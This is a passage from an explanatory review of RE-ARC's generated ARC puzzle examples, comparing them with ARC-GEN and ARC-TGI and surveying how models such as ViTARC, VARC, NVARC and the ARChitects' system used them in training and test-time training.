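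Counting a single feature avoids some of these problems. In more than half of the tasks, the number of colours in an example can take at least six values, so a researcher can train a model on examples with few colours and test it on examples with more. This doesn't work for the roughly one-third of tasks in which the number of colours is fixed. In most tasks, the number of objects can take at least ten values.

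### Should new examples be broader than the originals?

Hodel deliberately made RE-ARC's versions of the tasks more general than ARC's by removing restrictions that a task's original examples share but its rule doesn't seem to need. As a result, single examples can be much easier or harder than the originals. *ARC-GEN* (Moffitt, 2025) describes a Google project that, like RE-ARC, has a generator for each of the 400 training tasks, but aims to imitate the original examples as closely as possible.

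For example, RE-ARC varies task 543a7ed5 more than ARC-GEN does. Each original input has three pink rectangles, some with holes, on a 15-by-15 cyan background. In the output, every rectangle has a green border and the holes are yellow. RE-ARC varies the number of rectangles, their colours and the size of the grid. ARC-GEN keeps three pink rectangles on a 15-by-15 cyan grid and varies only their positions, sizes and holes. It rejects any grid whose holes cover fewer than six cells in total, the smallest total among the original examples.

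ARC-GEN can produce broader examples on request. A user can make the same function generate eight rectangles on a 28-by-28 grid and change the colours. The two projects therefore differ mainly in what their generators do by default.

RE-ARC and ARC-GEN also guard against different mistakes. A generator can be too narrow, for example if it never draws a rectangle with a hole. To prevent this, Moffitt worked out by hand the settings that make each ARC-GEN generator reproduce every original example of its task. Google's *ARC-GEN* code repository (2025) reports that all 400 generators pass this test. RE-ARC's verifiers check the outputs of the original examples, but nothing checks whether its generators could have produced those examples. Moffitt describes RE-ARC's range as containing the whole original range, which Hodel aimed for but did not test.

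Moffitt also ran two existing sets of programs, Hodel's verifiers and a set from BARC, on examples from three sources. BARC is a project that generates synthetic ARC tasks and has hand-written programs for some of the original tasks. The figures are percentages of tasks, not of examples.

| Programs | BARC's examples | RE-ARC's examples | ARC-GEN's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARC's programs | 100% | 3.7% (4 of 108 tasks) | 100% (108 of 108) |
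| RE-ARC's verifiers | 16.25% (65 of 400) | 100% | 100% (400 of 400) |

The 3.7% is the share of tasks that BARC's programs pass, not the share of RE-ARC's examples they get right. Moffitt marks each task as a pass or a fail, and a single wrong output is presumably enough to fail it, so a program could solve 999 of a task's 1,000 examples and still fail. The 16.25% is misleadingly low because BARC has examples for only 108 tasks and the other 292 count as failures. Hodel's verifiers pass 65 of the 108, or 60%.

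Moffitt attributes the low score in the first row to the greater variety of RE-ARC's examples, and the score doesn't show that the examples are wrong either. A program that looks for pink rectangles solves the original version of 543a7ed5 but fails once the rectangles can be blue. The original examples don't establish whether pink was part of the rule, so it is unclear from them whether the program or the new example is wrong.

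ARC-GEN's perfect scores are limited evidence that it closely imitates the original examples, since a generator that produced only a few easy kinds of example for each task could score just as well. But the scores are good evidence that Hodel's verifiers are correct, because the verifiers agreed with another programmer's generators on all 400 tasks. In Hodel's own test, he had written both the verifiers and the generators. The new evidence covers only grids that resemble the originals, and it would be weaker if Moffitt had used the verifiers to debug his code.

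Moffitt had a practical reason to stay close to the originals. ARC-GEN supplied the test examples for the 2025 Google Code Golf Championship, a contest to write the shortest Python programs, measured in bytes, that solve the 400 training tasks. Google awarded $100,000 in prizes. *The 2025 Google Code Golf Championship*, the announcement from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, says that ARC had few reference programs and that short, robust ones could fill the gap.

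If the original examples had been the only test, contestants could have stored the expected outputs in compressed form instead of programming each task's rule. ARC-GEN added 100,000 examples, about 250 per task, which made this approach uncompetitive because a program that stored so many grids would be far too long. RE-ARC could have supplied as many examples, but some programs that correctly solve the tasks as published would have failed on them.

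The choice has a drawback for anyone who wants to use the winning programs as reference solutions. In a contest that rewards shorter programs, a program for 543a7ed5 can save bytes by assuming that the grid is always 15 by 15. RE-ARC's examples would expose that assumption, but ARC-GEN's would not.

In March 2026, Google added 500 tasks from ARC-AGI-2, ARC's harder successor, to ARC-GEN. ARC-GEN is also the official generator for the 2026 NeuroGolf Championship, hosted by the AI conference IJCAI. According to IJCAI, entrants solve the ARC training tasks with the smallest, most efficient neural networks they can build.

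Moffitt says broader examples can bring "significant benefits" when the aim is to build systems that generalize more strongly, but are less useful than imitative examples for judging systems designed for the original tasks. He did not compare the two kinds by training models on them, and leaves that to future studies.

Lehmann, Khushbakht and colleagues (2026), in *ARC-TGI*, raise a different concern, that a few examples drawn independently may not together reveal the rule. In one of their tasks, three-by-three and five-by-five objects change in different ways. Suppose each example contains one object, with either size equally likely. With three training examples, there is a one-in-eight chance that they all show one size and the test shows the other, and nobody could solve that puzzle by reasoning. Their generators therefore produce whole tasks instead of single examples and keep drawing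 until the training examples include both sizes.

Generating whole tasks also allows variation that RE-ARC's design does not. Such a generator could make the enclosed areas yellow in one version of 00d62c1b and red in another, as long as the colour stays the same within each version. RE-ARC generates each example separately, so a colour that all examples must share has to be fixed in the code. The more careful approach has lower coverage, since *ARC-TGI* includes only 200 of the 400 training tasks.

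The concern about independent examples matters little for the experiments Hodel had in mind, where a model trains on hundreds of examples of one task, which will almost certainly include both sizes. It matters more when someone draws three or four RE-ARC examples and presents them as a new ARC puzzle. Lehmann and colleagues also trained three language models on their own tasks. On ARC's public evaluation tasks, two of the models did better than when trained on the original training tasks, and the third did equally well. But they didn't compare their tasks with ones whose examples were drawn independently, so the gain may come from having more data rather than from how the examples fit together.

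## Models trained on RE-ARC examples

### One model per task

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus with Vision Transformers*, ran Hodel's proposed experiment on all 400 training tasks. For each task they generated a million examples, trained a separate small model on nearly all of them and tested it on 1,000 it had not seen. The model had one attempt per example and had to get every cell right.

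Li and colleagues began with an ordinary vision transformer, a neural network that divides an image into patches (here, single cells) and learns which patches matter to which others. It solved only 18% of the test examples. The model had a million training examples per task, so a shortage of data probably wasn't the cause. They therefore looked at the wrong answers and found that many had the wrong grid size. The model received each grid as one long row of cells, without each cell's original row and column. For example, the eleventh cell starts the second row of a grid ten cells wide, but the third row of a grid five cells wide.

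Li and colleagues then padded all grids to the same size, marked their edges and gave the model each cell's row and column. This raised the score to 66%. Many of the remaining failures involved objects of several colours, which the model confused with similarly coloured cells elsewhere. Adding information about the distance between cells and which object each cell belongs to raised the score to 75% in the final model, ViTARC. It solved at least 95% of the test examples in more than half of the tasks. In 543a7ed5, the task with the pink rectangles, the ordinary transformer solved almost none of the test examples, while ViTARC solved almost all of them.

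On ten randomly chosen tasks, ViTARC solved about 0.5% of the test examples after training on 500,000 examples per task and 73% after training on a million. Li and colleagues attribute this need for data to the model's small size, 2.8 million parameters. Training time may also have contributed. The main models saw each example only once, and if the models in this comparison did too, those given 500,000 examples per task were also trained for half as long.

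In *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning*, Ingram and Merritt (2025) argue that ordinary transformers cannot solve some tasks, however much training data they get. They sorted the 400 tasks into nine categories according to the operations in Hodel's generators, and ranked the categories by how well transformers should handle them in theory. Simple colour changes and rotations rank high. Tracing connected shapes and repeating a step many times rank low, and fitting shapes into a space ranks lowest. They place 35.3% of the tasks in categories that suit transformers poorly.

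Rules applied to the generators' code reproduce 97.5% of these labels, but the categories came from that code, so this mainly shows that the labelling is consistent. A neural network given only the grids assigned the right category to 36% of tasks, compared with 11% by chance. It got 95% right in the dominant category, but a network that chose this category too often would also do well there. Ingram and Merritt acknowledge that differently written generators might have led to different categories. The 35.3% is therefore a theoretical estimate based on Hodel's code, not a measured share of tasks that transformers fail to learn.

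They also fine-tuned a small transformer on 400 examples of each of 302 tasks. On 210 of them, it got more than 80% of the cells right but fewer than 10% of the complete grids. Ingram and Merritt conclude that the model learned local patterns but could not combine them. However, many ARC tasks leave most of the grid unchanged. In the five-by-five puzzle with the green ring, a model that copied the input would get 24 of 25 cells right, or 96%, without learning anything about the rule.

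Their better evidence comes from ViTARC's results, which they did not produce. ViTARC averaged 77.7% on the tasks they rank highest and 51.9% on those they rank lowest, so the categories do seem to track difficulty. ViTARC scored 0% on one task, 137eaa0f, after a million examples, and they go too far in calling this "definitive evidence" of an architectural limit. At 500,000 examples, ViTARC did nearly as badly on tasks that it mostly solved at a million.

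### Preparing a model for unseen tasks

Within-task results like ViTARC's don't count as solving ARC, because the hidden tasks have rules the model has never met. Systems built for the competitions therefore use RE-ARC as preparation and adapt to each new task through test-time training. The MindsAI team pioneered test-time training on ARC. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, later tested its components one by one. For a new task with three examples, their procedure works like this:

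1. Set one example aside as a practice test and keep the other two as its given examples. Doing this with each example in turn makes three practice puzzles with known answers.
2. Make up to 250 puzzles out of these by rotating or mirroring the grids, swapping colours and changing the order of the examples.
3. Train the model briefly on these puzzles. Only a small set of added weights changes, and the original model stays intact.
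4. Answer the real test input in several rotated and mirrored versions, turn the answers back, and submit the two most common ones.
5. Discard the added weights before starting the next task.

Rotations that would break a task's rule in RE-ARC are harmless here because all the grids of a puzzle rotate together. If the blocks in 5521c0d9 move sideways in every example and in the test, the puzzle has a different rule but can still be solved.

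Akyürek and colleagues first trained a language model on RE-ARC examples, altered versions of them, and tasks from 6,426 new generators that GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote. Test-time training then raised the model's score on the 400 public evaluation tasks from 18.3% to 47.1%. The paper does not state how many RE-ARC examples were used.

The ARChitects, who won ARC Prize 2024 with 53.5% on the hidden tasks, relied more heavily on RE-ARC. *Product of Experts with LLMs* (Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, 2025) describes a version of their system that used RE-ARC as its only ARC-like data before test-time training. They wanted to avoid "conceptual leakage", in which a training set happens to contain puzzles like those in the evaluation set. This version solved 71.6% of the public evaluation tasks. The paper does not describe the competition entry's training data, which may have been different.

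After its initial training, the model scored 18.3%. Test-time training raised this to 44.5%, and better ways of finding and choosing answers raised it to 71.6%. The system collects every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 9% in any of 16 altered versions of the task. It then calculates each candidate's probability in 16 further versions and multiplies the results, which tends to rule out wrong answers that seem likely in only one version. With two versions, for example, an answer given 60% and 10% scores 0.06, while one given 40% both times scores 0.16.

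MindsAI, whose 2024 team included Hodel, reached 58% on the hidden tasks. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater*, by team members Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman, credits him with a "significant impact" on that year's success. In early 2024, the team added RE-ARC to a large training mix that included cellular automata, arithmetic, computer code and ordinary text. Cole and Osman report that RE-ARC improved performance but give no figure.

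Cole and Osman's medium-sized model, trained on all their data, scored 5% on the hidden tasks without test-time techniques and 39% with them. A larger model, trained on about a tenth of the data, went from 10% to 26%. They think extensive training helps because it teaches a model the basics, such as that a rule must fit every example, so that test-time training can mainly teach the new rule. The results fit this explanation but can't confirm it, because the models differ in size as well as in training.

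*ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2025) presents VARC, a vision transformer with only 18 million parameters and no pretraining on text or photographs. Hu and colleagues trained it on the original training tasks and 1,000 RE-ARC examples of each, about 400,000 examples in all. Unlike ViTARC, VARC is one model for all tasks and uses test-time training to solve new ones. Encoding positions in two dimensions also helped on unseen tasks, though less than it had helped ViTARC. Replacing one of VARC's two-dimensional position codes with a one-dimensional one lowered its score from 54.5% to 51.0%.

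NVARC, a 2025 system, took an approach similar to the ARChitects' on ARC-AGI-2. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) describes NVARC's training data as a mixture of synthetic puzzles, RE-ARC and two smaller collections of ARC-like tasks, with 3.26 million augmented samples in total. NVARC scored 27.64% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks, and a later release scored 29.72%. The difference may be due to chance, since identical runs of the later release typically differ by about two points.

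| System | RE-ARC data | Other ARC-like training data | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues | amount not stated | tasks written by language models | 47.1%, ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation |
| Franzen and colleagues | the whole training set | none | 71.6%, ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation |
| MindsAI | one set among many | many synthetic sets | 58%, ARC-AGI-1 hidden |
| VARC | about 400,000 examples | original training tasks | 54.5%, ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation |
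| NVARC | part of a mixture | synthetic puzzles and two other sets | 27.64%, ARC-AGI-2 hidden |

The table can't show which training data worked best, because the systems also differ in their models, test-time methods and evaluation tasks. These differences can have a large effect. Franzen and colleagues raised their score from 18.3% to 71.6% without changing the initial training data.

### How much RE-ARC adds

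Isolating RE-ARC's contribution requires training the same system with and without it. Akyürek, Franzen and Cole and their colleagues report no such comparison, but Hu and colleagues do. They varied the number of RE-ARC examples per task and, in a separate experiment, the number of training tasks. The table combines the results of both experiments, on the assumption that the second kept 1,000 RE-ARC examples per task.

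| Training before the test | RE-ARC examples in total | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 26.4% |
| 400 tasks, original examples only | 0 | 31.5% |
| 400 tasks, 10 RE-ARC examples each | 4,000 | 38.6% |
| 16 tasks, 1,000 each | 16,000 | 43.1% |
| 80 tasks, 1,000 each | 80,000 | 49.6% |
| 400 tasks, 100 each | 40,000 | 52.3% |
| 400 tasks, 1,000 each | 400,000 | 54.0% to 54.5% |

RE-ARC adds 22.5 points to VARC's score, nearly 21 of them from the first 100 examples per task. VARC also benefits from training on more rules. It did better with 40,000 examples spread over 400 tasks than with 80,000 spread over 80.

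Part of the gain might come from longer training, because making the same number of passes through a larger dataset takes longer. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026) partly tested this in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*. They trained VARC without RE-ARC, using rotated, mirrored and recoloured versions of the original examples, and showed it at least as many examples in total, counting repeats, as Hu and colleagues had. Its best score was 40.0%, even with about 20 times as much test-time training.

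That is still about 14 points below VARC's result with RE-ARC, so longer training and simple alterations don't replace the generated examples. The gap could be larger, because VARC with RE-ARC might also improve with more test-time training. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck did not test this because they wanted to limit their comparison to ARC's own training data.

In both studies, training VARC on the original tasks alone, before any test-time training, also added only about five points to its score. Most of the benefit of its initial training therefore depends on having many varied examples of each task. But TRM, a small network with 7 million parameters that refines its answer in repeated steps, still scored 44.6% without RE-ARC. It trained on about 1,000 altered versions of each task and, unlike VARC, on the given examples of all the evaluation tasks at once.

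These measurements come from a small network trained only on ARC data. RE-ARC could affect a language model with billions of parameters quite differently, because such a model has already learned a good deal about patterns and code.

### New rules instead of new examples

RE-ARC can generate any number of examples, but they follow only 400 rules. A model could be trained on a million green outlines filled with yellow without encountering a task in which each outline is filled with its own colour. BARC tries to overcome this limit by starting with a set of hand-written generators and having a language model write new ones, each of which can introduce a new rule.

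BARC's developers trained one model to write programs and another to output the answer grid directly. According to Franzen and colleagues, the first solved 38% of the public evaluation tasks, the second solved 43%, and the two combined solved 56.75%. When Akyürek and colleagues replaced their own model with BARC's grid model and applied their own test-time training, their score rose from 47.1% to 53.0%. This suggests that BARC's training prepared the model better, though the two models may also differ in ways other than their data.

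However, more rules do not always help. In their smaller experiments, Akyürek and colleagues got better results after test-time training when they left out the tasks from the 6,426 generators written by GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The quality of these tasks may have been a problem. They show six of them and could find no simple rule in three.

Nguyen and Trinh checked their synthetic tasks much more strictly. They built 12,000 rules, rejected any that behaved like an earlier one, and required each task's examples to rule out a list of similar rules. When they trained NVARC's released model further on 1,920 real ARC tasks, its average score on hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks rose from 28.96% to 31.72%. No version trained on the synthetic tasks, including one that used all 95,993, improved on the model trained on real tasks.

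One likely reason is that the synthetic tasks don't look much like ARC tasks. The output grid has the same dimensions as the input in only 10% of the synthetic examples, compared with 70% in the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2. RE-ARC has far fewer rules, but people designed all of them for ARC. A generated rule may also happen to match an evaluation task, a risk that RE-ARC avoids.

### Does this defeat the purpose of ARC?

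Chollet designed ARC to measure how efficiently a system learns something new from a few examples. According to Ingram and Merritt, he objects to "buying skill" with large amounts of data and computing power. Training on hundreds of thousands of generated examples seems to fit that description.

The usual defense of training on RE-ARC is that the hidden tasks have different rules, so a model can't pass the test by memorizing RE-ARC's examples. RE-ARC covers only the public training tasks, which ARC provides for training anyway. The ARChitects' results support this defense. After training on RE-ARC, their model solved less than a fifth of the evaluation tasks, and it needed each task's own examples to solve many more.

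This answers the objection about memorization, but not the one about efficiency. VARC needed about 400,000 examples and a combination of several models to reach 60.4%, about the same as the 60.2% that an average person scores on these tasks without any such training. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because people have years of experience with shapes and objects. But two systems with the same ARC score may differ greatly in how efficiently they learn, since the score doesn't measure how much data they needed.

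General-purpose models have meanwhile made specialized training less important for high scores. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had reached 82.8% on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks, ahead of every system in the table above that was tested on the same tasks. Franzen and colleagues put o3's cost at $17 per task, compared with about two cents for their own system.

On ARC-AGI-2, even fairly small general-purpose models now do better than grid models such as NVARC. ARC Prize measured the open model Qwen3.8-27B at 42.4% on a hidden set, at $0.45 per task. In November 2026, Nguyen and Trinh reported 56.67% for a related model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, under the competition's limit of twelve hours on four graphics processors. Their improved version of NVARC averaged 33.06% under the same limit. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next did get some help from ARC data, because Nguyen and Trinh used the training tasks to decide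 which parts of the model to remove to make it fit on the hardware.

A team that only wants a high score may therefore gain more from a strong general model than from more RE-ARC examples. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck point out that the training sources of such models are often unknown, so it is unclear how much of their performance comes from ARC-like data. RE-ARC is still useful for small models trained from scratch, and for experiments in which researchers need to know exactly what a model was trained on.
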